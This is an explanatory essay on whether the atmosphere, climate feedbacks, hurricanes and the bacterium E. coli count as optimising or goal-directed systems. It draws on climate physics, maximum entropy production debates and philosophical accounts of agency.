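Lorenz concluded that nobody could predict the weather of the distant future without knowing its present state exactly, but he thought the limit could be "a few days or a few centuries". Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual estimate of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. Later experiments with more detailed models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

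In Lorenz's three equations, small errors grow at the same average rate whatever their size, so making the starting data ten times more accurate always extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. The real atmosphere's forecast limit is harder to extend because the atmosphere has motions of many sizes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that very small errors first grow in small, fast motions and then spread to larger ones. Smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement in the data extends the forecast by less than the one before. Researchers call this the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

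Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran forecasts from past dates and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts fitted what had happened. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Such starting conditions therefore exist for GraphCast, but finding them required knowing the outcome. In a second model, Pangu-Weather, the same starting conditions reduced the error by only 21 per cent at best, so some of the adjustments probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

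Such models may also be unable to show how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that machine-learning weather models typically lack the butterfly effect, which they attribute to training data that leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-day steps was skilful for 9.3 days. In the version that uses one-hour steps, very small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. But even if the true limit is a month, two slightly different atmospheres don't tend to become more alike.

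### Which of these is an optimising system?

The exact weather on a given date fails Flint's test for an optimising system because the atmosphere, if disturbed today, won't return to the weather it would otherwise have had next month. The final positions of billiard balls fail the test for the same reason.

The answer changes if the target is the whole attractor instead of one point on it. Lorenz's attractor has no volume, so it is tiny compared with the region from which paths move towards it, and a path pushed off it soon rejoins it. Similarly, when climate modellers start a simulated atmosphere with no wind, it develops jet streams and the usual kinds of storms within weeks or months. The atmosphere reaches the target of "ordinary weather for this planet" from many starting points, though not the same weather on a particular date.

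The statistics of the weather also return, but they describe a long stretch of weather, or the probability of each kind of weather at a given time of year, rather than the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Lorenz noted that long enough sections of a path that stays on the attractor have similar statistics, though they never match in detail. Trnka, in *Naturally, the weather*, quotes a US climate research centre that modelled such variations as "a stable linear multivariate process" driven by noise. In a stable process, departures from the average shrink, as the temperature difference between a cooling cup of tea and the room does, but the noise keeps producing new departures.

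| What we follow | After a disturbance | Flint's test |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weather on a date | It grows more and more different from what it would have been | Fails |
| Whether the atmosphere is on its attractor | It returns within weeks or months | Passes |
| The statistics of the weather | They return over years, if sunlight and the make-up of the air stay the same | Passes |
| Global mean temperature | It returns over years or decades, under the same condition | Passes |

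All four rows describe the same air, governed by the same physical laws. *The ground of optimization* acknowledges that a system can move towards a target along some dimensions and not others, and leaves open how to treat such cases in general. The question "Is the weather an optimising system?" therefore has an answer only for a specified variable.

### Why the mean temperature returns

One equation captures much of the behaviour of global mean temperature:

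C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the planet's temperature minus the temperature at which it originally lost as much energy as it gained. C is the heat needed to warm one square metre of the surface layer by one degree. F is any extra energy coming in, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming, both in watts per square metre.

The Earth loses more energy when it warms because warmer things radiate more. It gives off an average of about 240 watts per square metre, as much as a simple radiating surface at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so one degree of warming adds about 4 × 240/255, or 3.8 watts per square metre. More detailed calculations, which allow for differences between places and heights, give a lower figure. The notes *Climate Sensitivity and Feedbacks* put it at 3.2.

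When F is zero, the equation is the one for the cup of tea, with k equal to λ/C. Suppose the layer that warms and cools is the top 100 metres of the ocean, for which C is about 4.2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree. The return time is then

C/λ = (4.2 × 10⁸)/3.2 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

A departure from the balance temperature shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size after four years and to about 14 per cent after eight.

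But warming also causes other changes, many of which add to it. Warm air can hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and sea ice shrink and expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. High clouds rise, so their tops stay about as cold as before and emit about the same amount of heat to space, even though the surface below is warmer. These are positive feedbacks, and they offset part of the extra radiation.

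The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adds all these effects to the basic radiative response to get a net feedback. In its latest full assessment, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gives a net feedback of −1.16 watts per square metre per degree. The minus sign means the feedback opposes warming, so λ in the equation above is 1.16. The positive feedbacks therefore cancel nearly two-thirds of the 3.2 watts, and the return time increases from about 4 years to about 11. The uncertainty range for λ is 0.51 to 1.81, which corresponds to return times from 26 years down to 7.

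Clouds account for the largest part of that uncertainty. Forster and colleagues estimate that their net effect amplifies warming, by 0.42 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. They consider it very unlikely that clouds reduce warming overall, so clouds probably don't help stabilise the planet's temperature.

A single layer of water is also a crude model of the ocean. After a short cooling, the deep ocean is still nearly as warm as before and helps warm the surface, so the surface at first recovers faster than the equation predicts. A change in the energy balance that lasts for centuries also changes the temperature of the deep ocean, and the surface then takes much longer to settle.

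### A balance point that moves

The haze from an eruption clears, so F goes back to zero. A lasting rise in carbon dioxide is different. Forster and colleagues estimate that doubling the amount in the air adds 3.93 watts per square metre. The temperature stops changing when the two sides of the balance are equal, that is, when

T = F/λ = 3.93/1.16 ≈ 3.4 °C

Without the positive feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.93/3.2, or about 1.2 °C. Forster and colleagues' best estimate with the feedbacks is 3 °C, based partly on evidence from past climates and from the warming since the nineteenth century. If an eruption then cooled the planet, it would recover to the new temperature, not the one before the doubling. The weaker the net stabilising feedback, the further the balance point moves and the longer the temperature takes to reach it.

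Carbon dioxide affects the climate by changing how easily heat escapes to space. Doubling it from its preindustrial level replaces fewer than three in every ten thousand molecules of the air, so it could look like a dial, where a small adjustment sets a new target. But an oven dial works only because another part of the oven compares its setting with the temperature. In Flint's terms, adding carbon dioxide is more like reshaping the valley than reprogramming the robot.

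A controller with a set point can get rid of a lasting error completely. Suppose an imaginary device adds or removes heat at a rate u, and keeps changing that rate for as long as the temperature is wrong:

C dT/dt = F − λT + u

du/dt = −KT

K is a positive number that determines how fast the device responds. If the planet is too warm, T is positive and u keeps falling. u can stop falling only when T is back to zero, and by then u equals −F, which means the device has cancelled the whole effect of the carbon dioxide. Engineers call this integral control because the correction depends on the error added up over time.

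But a set point alone doesn't guarantee such a result. A simpler device might make its correction proportional to the current error, so that u = −KT. The temperature then settles at F/(λ + K). If K is 10, doubling carbon dioxide still leaves the planet about 0.35 °C too warm. A planet with this device behaves exactly like one with a larger λ, so nobody could tell from the temperature alone whether the planet had a controller. They would have to look for the part that holds the reference value.

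Nobody has found such a part in the climate. Singh and O'Neill (2021), in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, describe a calculation that is difficult without one. Calculating how much of a system's energy is available to do work requires a reference temperature. For a power station, this can be the temperature of the surrounding air, but researchers disagree about what to use for the whole climate and generally pick something near 250 kelvin. Singh and O'Neill observe that the only technically correct choice is the temperature of deep space, a few degrees above absolute zero, which the Earth would approach only after the Sun had died.

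### Frozen oceans and dissolving rock

The equation with a fixed λ works only for fairly small changes. If the planet cooled enough, ice would spread towards the equator and reflect more sunlight, which would cool the planet further. Past a certain point, this positive feedback would outweigh the restoring effect, and ice would cover almost the whole planet.

A simple calculation shows why the planet could stay frozen. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. It now reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs 238 watts, which balances the radiation from a surface at −18 °C. An ice-covered Earth might reflect 60 per cent and absorb only 136 watts, which balances the radiation from a surface at about −52 °C. The greenhouse effect keeps the ground warmer than these temperatures in both cases. The climate therefore has two attractors under the same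 Sun, each with its own basin. In 1969, Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers independently found in simple models that a modest reduction in sunlight could tip the Earth into the frozen state.

Geologists have found evidence of ice near the equator about 700 million years ago, during what they call Snowball Earth episodes. The climate had recovered from countless eruptions before then, but it could evidently still leave its basin. Flint says that an optimising system "dies" when this happens. The word is misleading for the climate, because the frozen state would be just as stable and would also recover from small disturbances, although its conditions would kill most life.

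The way out of a frozen state probably involves a much slower feedback. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain to make a weak acid, which breaks down silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air. In a warm, wet climate, the rocks break down faster and remove more of the gas, which cools the planet. In a cold, dry climate, removal slows and the gas builds up. On a frozen Earth, it would nearly stop, and volcanic carbon dioxide could accumulate for millions of years until the ice melted. (Living things speed up the breakdown of rock today, but the chemistry doesn't depend on them.)

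If M is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and ocean, V the supply from volcanoes and W(T) the rate of removal at temperature T, then

dM/dt = V − W(T)

This resembles the equation for integral control. If the Sun becomes slightly brighter, the planet warms, removal of carbon dioxide exceeds supply, and the amount of carbon dioxide falls until W(T) equals V again. That happens at the original temperature, so the feedback cancels the effect of a lasting disturbance. This takes several hundred thousand years, which is far too slow to prevent the warming from carbon dioxide that people release over a century or two. In reality the cancellation is also imperfect, because the rate of removal depends on rainfall, the kinds of rock at the surface and the amount of carbon dioxide itself, as well as on temperature.

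Rock weathering is the closest thing in the lifeless climate to a controller that corrects until the error is gone, but nothing in it compares the temperature with a reference value. The volcanic supply of carbon dioxide fixes the temperature at which supply balances removal by weathering, but only as a lip of rock fixes the level of a mountain lake. It is not a reference value, because if volcanoes became more active, the balance temperature would rise and no part of the system would register the change as an error.

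### Does the atmosphere maximise something?

Nothing so far requires the climate to be the best at anything. The strongest claim that it optimises something is the maximum entropy production hypothesis, which the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge introduced in 1975. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out. If heat flows at a rate H from a region at temperature T₁ to a colder one at T₂, both in kelvin, it produces entropy at the rate

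H/T₂ − H/T₁

Under the second law of thermodynamics, this production can't be negative. As Singh and O'Neill explain, the law also means that a steady climate must send as much entropy into space as it receives and produces. Paltridge's hypothesis is that the climate also has to produce entropy as fast as it can, which the second law doesn't require.

His model divided the Earth into bands of latitude. He could estimate how much sunlight each band absorbed and how much heat it radiated, but the winds and currents that carry heat between bands were too complicated to calculate. *Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle for Past and Present Climates* (2013) explains that he instead chose the flows that made the sum of γᵢ/Tᵢ as large as possible, where γᵢ is the heat that the flow brings into band i and Tᵢ is the temperature there. The only constraint was that the γᵢ added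 up to zero, since moving heat around neither creates nor destroys it. The resulting temperatures and heat flows were close to the real ones, although the model included nothing about the dynamics of the winds.

A model with two boxes of equal area, one warm and one cold, illustrates this. Suppose the warm box absorbs 290 watts of sunlight per square metre and the cold one 190, and each radiates 210 watts per square metre plus 2 watts for every degree above 0 °C. If no heat flows between them, the warm box settles at 40 °C and the cold one at −10 °C. Each watt per square metre that flows from the warm box to the cold one cools the warm box by half a degree and warms the cold one by the same amount.

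| Heat flow (W/m²) | Warm box (°C) | Cold box (°C) | Entropy production (mW/m² per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | 35 | −5 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Entropy production is zero if no heat flows, and also if so much flows that the temperatures are equal. It must therefore peak somewhere in between, as *Maximum Entropy Production and Non-Gaussian Climate Variability* (2016) points out. Here, it peaks at a heat flow of about 25 watts, which leaves the boxes 25 degrees apart. This is a plausible climate, even though the calculation uses very little information.

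### How good is the evidence?

The way Paltridge found his result weakens it as evidence. According to *Entropy production rates of the climate* (2020), he searched widely for a quantity whose maximum or minimum would give realistic heat flows, and by his own account he "stumbled upon" this one. A search through enough quantities is likely to turn up one that fits, although his had to fit many bands at once, which is more demanding than the after-the-fact ranking that worried Altair.

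The rule also ignores the planet's rotation. With equations like those in the two-box example, the peak always comes when the flow has removed about half of the original temperature difference, however fast the planet spins. *Planetary Atmospheres as Non-Equilibrium Condensed Matter* (2011) objects that rotation deflects winds and hinders the flow of heat out of the tropics. A faster-spinning planet should therefore have a larger temperature difference between equator and pole, and a slower one should have hardly any. On this view, the rule's match for the Earth is apparently a coincidence.

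In 2001, the planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz and colleagues tested Paltridge's rule on Mars and on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Their two-box calculation gave roughly the right temperature differences for both. Titan has a difference of a few degrees, although one might expect its winds to remove almost all of it because the atmosphere is thick and the moon takes about 16 days to rotate. Paltridge hadn't chosen his rule to fit Titan, so this is better evidence than the match for the Earth. But it isn't decisive, because a sceptic could call a few degrees almost nothing. On Mars, carbon dioxide releases heat as it freezes onto the winter pole, which stops the temperature there from falling much further whatever the winds are doing.

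Researchers have also tried to remove some of Paltridge's assumptions. *Present and Last Glacial Maximum climates as states of maximum entropy production* (2011) drops his treatment of clouds and ocean currents, applies the rule to vertical as well as horizontal heat flows, and covers both the present and the last ice age. In *A simplified climate model and maximum entropy production*, Faraoni (2020) solved a simplified model exactly and proved that its solution is a maximum. He notes that nobody had sketched such a proof for Paltridge's original model until twenty years after its publication. But such a proof doesn't establish that the real climate follows the model.

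It is also unclear why this particular entropy should matter. In 1984, Christopher Essex objected that Paltridge had left out the entropy produced when matter absorbs and emits radiation. Singh and O'Neill confirm that radiation accounts for most of the Earth's entropy production. Most of the rest comes from processes involving water, such as evaporation and falling rain, so the hypothesis concerns only a small part of the total.

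The physicist Roderick Dewar tried to give a general justification for maximum entropy production. He built on the work of Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 treated statistical physics as a way of reasoning from incomplete information. Jaynes's method assigns probabilities by assuming nothing beyond what is known. Dewar applied it to whole histories of a system instead of its states at one moment, and argued that the most probable behaviour is the one that produces the most entropy. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007) finds that Dewar's two derivations lead to different principles: one gives a minimum of entropy production, and the other gives a maximum of a different kind from Paltridge's. *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) works through an example in which Paltridge's kind of maximum doesn't occur.

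Virgo (2011), in *Thermodynamics and the structure of living systems*, proposes a narrower principle, which he thinks can apply when the difference that drives a flow shrinks as the flow increases. He calls this a negative feedback boundary condition. The two boxes satisfy it, since each extra watt of flow brings their temperatures one degree closer together. A pot between a stove and a window, both at fixed temperatures, doesn't satisfy it. Entropy production there would rise with the flow without peaking, so the principle would just predict the largest possible flow. Virgo gives a statistical argument for his version and says evidence from climate science supports it in at least some cases.

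This makes the hypothesis more precise, but Singh and O'Neill still call the principle controversial and say that theoretical and modelling problems hinder its wide acceptance. The principle has given some good estimates from very little information, but there is no agreed explanation yet of why it works or when it will fail.

### Is a maximum a goal?

Even if the hypothesis were true, it wouldn't follow that the atmosphere had the goal of producing entropy. Light, for comparison, takes the fastest route from a lamp above a swimming pool to a coin on the bottom. Because light is slower in water than in air, that route bends at the surface instead of following a straight line.

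The speeds of light in air and water fix how much the ray bends at the surface, and the least total time follows from that, without the light comparing the routes in advance. The person who posed the problem also made the coin a destination. The lamp sends out light in every direction, and most of it never reaches the coin.

Light doesn't always take the quickest route. In a round room with a mirrored wall, a lamp against the wall and an observer directly opposite, some light reaches the observer after bouncing off the wall halfway between them. This is the longest possible route with one bounce. If reaching a minimum or maximum were a goal, light would have to aim for the shortest travel time when it enters a pool of water and the longest in this room. The law requires only that a tiny change in the route make almost no difference to the travel time, which is true near both a minimum and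 a maximum.

Physicists can restate many laws of motion in this way. Singh and O'Neill mention one such principle, stationary action, as another way to derive the equations of a fluid. It gives the same motions as the ordinary equations, which describe how forces act at each moment, so it isn't evidence of a goal that those equations leave out. They add that it works only for systems without friction. The real atmosphere has friction, so the principle's success elsewhere is no reason to think that the atmosphere must maximise entropy production.

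If the atmosphere had the goal of producing entropy, we would also expect it to get around an obstacle by carrying heat in some other way, as the robot lifts the ball over a fence. Rotation is such an obstacle. If the critics are right about fast-spinning planets, the winds there carry less heat, the poles stay colder, and nothing in the atmosphere brings entropy production back to its maximum.

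## A hurricane and a bacterium: does sustaining oneself give a system goals?

Unlike the atmosphere as a whole, a hurricane has a beginning and an end. It usually lasts a week or two, and its own winds help supply the energy that keeps them blowing. Physicists call it a dissipative structure, a pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it. Living things also depend on a flow of energy. Several philosophers and biologists think that goals begin with self-maintenance, because a system that has to keep itself going can fail to do so. If self-maintenance is enough for goals, hurricanes probably have some. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a useful comparison because it has no brain yet swims towards food.

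### How a hurricane keeps going

Emanuel (1991), in *The Theory of Hurricanes*, counts about 80 rotating storms a year over the tropical oceans. Roughly 60 per cent of them reach wind speeds above 32 metres per second, at which point people in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific call them hurricanes. The winds sustain themselves through a loop:

1. Air near the surface spirals in towards the low pressure at the storm's centre. It picks up water vapour from the sea, and does so faster when the wind is stronger.
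2. Close to the centre, the moist air rises in a ring of tall cloud called the eyewall. It expands and cools as it rises, so the vapour condenses and releases heat.
3. The heat keeps the middle of the storm warmer than the surrounding air at the same height. Warm air is less dense, so the air above the centre weighs less and the pressure at the surface stays low.
4. The low pressure draws in more air, which circles faster as it nears the centre, just as a skater spins faster by pulling in her arms. The stronger wind then speeds up evaporation.

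This is positive feedback, and it involves a huge amount of heat. According to the online textbook collection LibreTexts, an average Atlantic hurricane drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day over a circle 665 kilometres in radius. Condensing that much water releases heat at a rate of about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, around 200 times the world's electricity generating capacity. Only a small part of this heat becomes wind energy.

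A hurricane's outside supply of energy is the sea. The air just above a tropical ocean is usually less than 1 °C cooler than the water, but it isn't saturated, so water can evaporate into it. About 10⁸ joules would have to pass through each square metre of the surface to bring the atmosphere into balance with the ocean. Emanuel thinks it is misleading to say, as people often do, that condensation drives the hurricane. The vapour condenses only because the storm raises it, so the heat from condensation is not an outside supply. He compares the claim to saying that a lift goes up because its counterweight comes down, which is correct about the energy but leaves out the motor.

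In Emanuel's account, a hurricane depends on energy from the sea, and its own activity increases that supply. This makes it more like an organism, in one respect, than it is in an older theory that Jule Charney and Arnt Eliassen proposed in 1964. Their theory gave the sea a much smaller role and held that young storms grow on energy already stored in the tropical air. Emanuel rejects it because the air over tropical oceans stores hardly any energy of the right kind. Such energy does sometimes build up over continents outside the tropics, so the theory predicts that hurricanes should start there and not at sea.

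Emanuel treats a mature hurricane as a Carnot engine, the most efficient engine that could run between two given temperatures. Air takes up heat at the temperature of the sea, rises through the eyewall, loses heat to space from the top of the storm about 15 kilometres up, and eventually sinks again far away. With a sea surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and outflow at 200 kelvin (−73 °C), the efficiency is

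(300 − 200)/300 = 1/3

In this ideal case, a third of the heat the air takes from the sea drives the winds. Friction, mostly between the wind and the water, uses up that energy as fast as a steady storm produces it.

A rough calculation shows why the winds don't grow for ever. The supply of energy is about proportional to the wind speed v, while friction uses up energy in proportion to v³. The energy of the wind therefore changes at the rate

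Av − Bv³

where A depends on the efficiency and on how dry the air is, and B depends on the friction. The two terms balance at v = √(A/B). At half this speed, the supply is half as large but friction is only an eighth as large, so the wind strengthens. At one and a half times this speed, the supply is 1.5 times as large and friction about 3.4 times as large, so the wind weakens. The balanced speed is an attractor.

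Emanuel points out that hurricanes never arise without an earlier disturbance. The formula wrongly implies that any breeze over a warm sea should grow into one. In a computer model that he and Richard Rotunno published in 1987, the winds grew only if the initial vortex was strong and compact enough, and weaker vortices died away. The tropical atmosphere therefore seems to have two basins of attraction, one leading to ordinary weather and the other to a hurricane.

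Few storms reach the greatest strength the theory allows, and several things can weaken them until they are ordinary weather. Over land, the supply of vapour falls and the rougher ground increases friction. Cold water reduces evaporation. Wind shear, a difference in wind between the lower and upper atmosphere, tilts the storm and lets dry air into its core. A hurricane also weakens itself by stirring up colder water from below, especially if it moves slowly.

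A hurricane's path depends mainly on the winds around it, which carry it along much as a river carries an eddy. In the tropics they usually push it west, and further from the equator they often turn it east. The storm's own circulation adds a slow drift westward and towards the pole, because it moves air between latitudes where the Earth's rotation has different effects. That drift tends to take the storm towards colder water. Nobody has found a mechanism by which a hurricane detects warm water and turns towards it.

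### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with several thin, rotating filaments called flagella. When all of them turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run, typically for about a second. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

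The bacterium can't aim at food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Suppose it can move only forwards or backwards along a line, at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. Including two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so on average the cell moves towards the food at nearly 4 micrometres per second.

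The cell is so small that the concentration at its two ends is almost the same. It therefore compares concentrations over time, roughly the last second against the few seconds before. This requires some kind of memory, which the cell keeps in its receptors. The more active the receptors are, the more often the cell tumbles. When an attractive chemical binds to them, their activity drops at once and the run continues. Meanwhile, one enzyme attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active again, and another removes the tags.

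In a simple model, the first enzyme works at a steady rate R and the second works in proportion to the receptors' activity a. The number of tags, m, then changes at the rate

dm/dt = R − Ba

where B is a positive constant. If the concentration of food rises and stays high, a drops, and m increases until a is back at R/B. The cell then tumbles at its usual rate, even though there is more food than before. Biologists call this adaptation. It lets the cell respond to changes across a very wide range of concentrations, since m always catches up with the present level. Because m takes time to do so, it serves as a record of the recent past, and the receptors' activity depends on how the present differs from that record.

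The equation has the same form as the one for rock weathering, so that form doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a planet. But the stored quantities have different effects. Carbon dioxide in the air directly changes the temperature that governs its own removal. The methyl groups help determine whether the cell keeps swimming in the same direction, but they don't change the amount of food in the water.

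A hurricane and a bacterium both take in energy and increase their supply by their own activity, but they differ in other ways:

| | Hurricane | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of energy | Heat from the sea, mainly through evaporation | Chemicals that the cell takes in and breaks down |
| Boundary | No fixed edge; air flows in near the surface and out at the top | A membrane that the cell makes and repairs |
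| Parts | Air and water that existed before the storm | Proteins and other molecules, many of which the cell builds |
| Direction of travel | Depends mainly on the surrounding winds | Random, but with longer runs towards food |
| Record of the past | Spin, moisture and a trail of cooled water, none of which directs it towards warmth | Methyl groups, which the cell uses in deciding when to tumble |
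| Effect of a falling supply | The wind weakens, which reduces the supply further | The cell tumbles sooner and tries another direction |
| Reproduction | Each storm needs a new disturbance | The cell grows and divides |

How each system responds to a falling supply seems to matter most for the question of goals. When a hurricane crosses onto cooler water, the loop that built it up works in reverse and makes the shortage worse. When a bacterium swims away from food, it responds in a way that tends to correct the shortage.

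### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose that an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to define its boundary (individuality). It must be a source of activity and not only be acted on (interactional asymmetry). Its activity must be subject to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail (normativity).

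They illustrate the conditions with five examples. A gas in a container has no individuality, because the container holds it together. A cell that swells as water seeps through its membrane is an individual, but it isn't the source of the flow. A kitten warmed by its mother isn't the source of the warmth either, even though the warmth keeps it alive. A tremor in someone with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but serves no norm. Only the fifth example, a bacterium that swims in response to its own metabolism, counts as an agent.

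Asymmetry is harder to define than it seems. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its movements would exclude a gliding bird, which uses the wind. Looking for the stronger causal influence doesn't work either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it both move as gravity dictates. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at what changes the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, then

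dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

where p is some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. The third is one-sided, and applies only at certain times. The diver's muscles change p by pushing her off the edge, after which gravity does the rest.

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition requires an agent to be a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down on its own. The agent must also change the conditions of its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of those processes. They say explicitly that this doesn't require life. The processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits, for instance.

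A hurricane comes surprisingly close to meeting this definition. Its wind, evaporation, rising air and low pressure would each die away without the others. The wind also roughens the sea, and Emanuel notes that a rougher surface passes heat to the air more quickly. The storm therefore changes a condition of its interaction with the sea in a way that helps to maintain the storm. One could object that the roughness is just another variable in the first two equations, not a condition that the storm changes. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as changing a condition, and the answer may depend on how an observer describes the system, as with the thermostat's changing rule.

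They have a better reason for excluding hurricanes. Their explanation of the definition adds that an agent's interactions must compensate for deviations from a norm, and that both the norm and the compensation must come from within the agent. A hurricane over cold water makes the deviation worse. Friction does bring its winds back down if they briefly exceed the balanced speed, but this doesn't protect the storm's energy supply.

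It is also unclear how fully *E. coli* meets the condition. Much of its swimming doesn't depend on its metabolism. For example, it is attracted to fucose, a sugar it can't use that resembles one it can. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that regulation must involve the whole system, not a separate part that follows a fixed rule whatever state the system is in. The receptors that respond to fucose look like such a part. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its own energy supply, so some of its behaviour fits the definition better.

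The distinction affects the result of the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the thermostat, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A bacterium that relied on its fucose receptors would keep swimming towards fucose even if it became poisonous. One that responded to its own energy supply would stop approaching a chemical that no longer provided energy, so it would pass at least a simple version of the test, even without counting the evolution of its species as part of the system.

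Barandiaran and colleagues also warn against crediting the bacterium with too much. An observer sees it move through space towards food, but for the bacterium there are only changes in concentration over time and in how its flagella turn. If it has a goal, that goal can't be to reach a particular place, because nothing in the bacterium registers where it is.

### Processes that hold each other back

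Deacon and García-Valdecasas class storms as terminal processes and living processes as target-directed. They argue that a self-organising flow undermines itself. Its pattern forms because it uses up an energy difference more effectively than disorderly motion would, which hastens the end of the difference that drives it. They also argue that such a flow can't reproduce and can only spread by disturbing the matter next to it, as when one vortex sets off another.

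Part of their argument depends on the disputed claim that these flows maximise entropy production. But they don't need the flows to maximise it, only to deplete their own supply, as a hurricane does when it cools the sea it draws heat from.

This can't be the whole difference, though, because a bacterium also uses up its food. Some self-organising flows also last a long time. Astronomers have observed Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm, for well over a century. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that such a flow can continue for as long as something renews the energy difference, but they think organisms differ in having a way to stop their own processes from running to the end.

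They explain how this could happen with an imaginary assembly of molecules called an autogen, which combines two processes:

- **Mutual catalysis.** Molecule A speeds up the making of molecule B from raw materials nearby, and B speeds up the making of A. Their numbers grow faster and faster. Left to itself, this process stops when the raw materials run short or the molecules drift too far apart to help one another.
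- **Shell formation.** Molecules of another kind, C, fit together into a sheet that closes up into a hollow shell, like the shell of a virus. Left to itself, this process stops when too few loose molecules remain.

The processes become linked if making A and B also produces C. C is then most plentiful where A and B are, so shells tend to form around them. A closed shell keeps A and B together but cuts them off from raw materials, which stops the reaction before it has used everything up. If something later breaks the shell where raw materials are available, A and B start reacting again and make more C, which forms a new shell. If the pieces have scattered and there is enough material, two autogens may form where there was one.

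Each process provides what the other needs and also keeps it from reaching its natural end. Deacon and García-Valdecasas therefore call the closed autogen the target. It preserves the ability of both processes to start again, and the assembly returns to it after damage, perhaps with entirely new molecules. They say an autogen could evolve, because it passes on its organisation when it multiplies, and they think chemists could build one from the kinds of reaction that living things use.

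The model gives a clear reason to treat hurricanes differently. A hurricane's wind and evaporation each provide what the other needs, as an autogen's two processes do, but neither restrains the other. Friction limits the wind but doesn't save any heat for later. When the heat supply fails, the hurricane leaves no dormant form that could restart over warm water, although its remnants occasionally provide the disturbance that a new storm needs.

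Someone could still object that a closed autogen is just an attractor, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. It is inert, and whether it rebuilds itself depends on what is in the surrounding water. Deacon and García-Valdecasas can answer that the ball only returns to a place, while the autogen rebuilds an arrangement that makes further rebuilding possible. That difference is real, but they also say that the closed state has "intrinsic value" for the autogen, even though the autogen has no experience. They need a separate argument for this, because the chemistry establishes only that the closed state preserves the autogen, not that being preserved is good for it.

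### Goals that a system can fail to reach

A theory of goals also has to allow for failure. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, strengthen Bedau's point about defective systems. They argue that if a goal were simply an attractor, nothing could ever fail, and since every organism dies, the main goal of living would be to die. Likewise, the fact that every hurricane decays doesn't make decay its goal.

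They keep the idea of attractors but complicate it. In their comparison, a ball rolls over a stretched elastic blanket, and its weight changes the slopes that guide it. Clamps and stakes can also change the blanket's shape. The agent is the whole arrangement, not the ball, which only goes where the slopes take it. The arrangement shapes the slopes for a time and reshapes them once the ball has arrived, just as someone who has had a drink is no longer drawn to the fridge.

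Barandiaran and Rama then propose three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

- The system must start the behaviour in relation to a goal.
- It must be able to adjust on the way, by correcting for disturbances or trying another method.
- It must stop in a way that reflects what happened. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again, changes its method or gives up for a reason connected with its other goals.

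Their example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. She finds none in the fridge or at the shop, gets some from a café, and then has to look for the glass. The drink and the glass are both means to larger goals, such as feeling at home among friends. Failure matters because of how it affects those goals. If she can't get ginger ale at all, she can still try to feel at home in some other way.

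A hurricane doesn't meet these requirements. Reaching warm water only makes it stronger, and it has no other method to try over cold water. *E. coli* meets them only in part. It corrects its course when the concentration falls, and it returns to its usual rate of tumbling when the concentration stops rising. But it has only one way of searching, and it would keep using it however many times it had failed. Barandiaran and Rama designed the requirements for animals whose habits support one another, so a bacterium could fall short of them and still have simpler goals.

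Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that agents involve a special kind of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. On this view, a hurricane's balanced wind speed is an equilibrium in a system without goals. The distinction is clear, but someone who regards goals as a kind of equilibrium would need a further reason to accept it.

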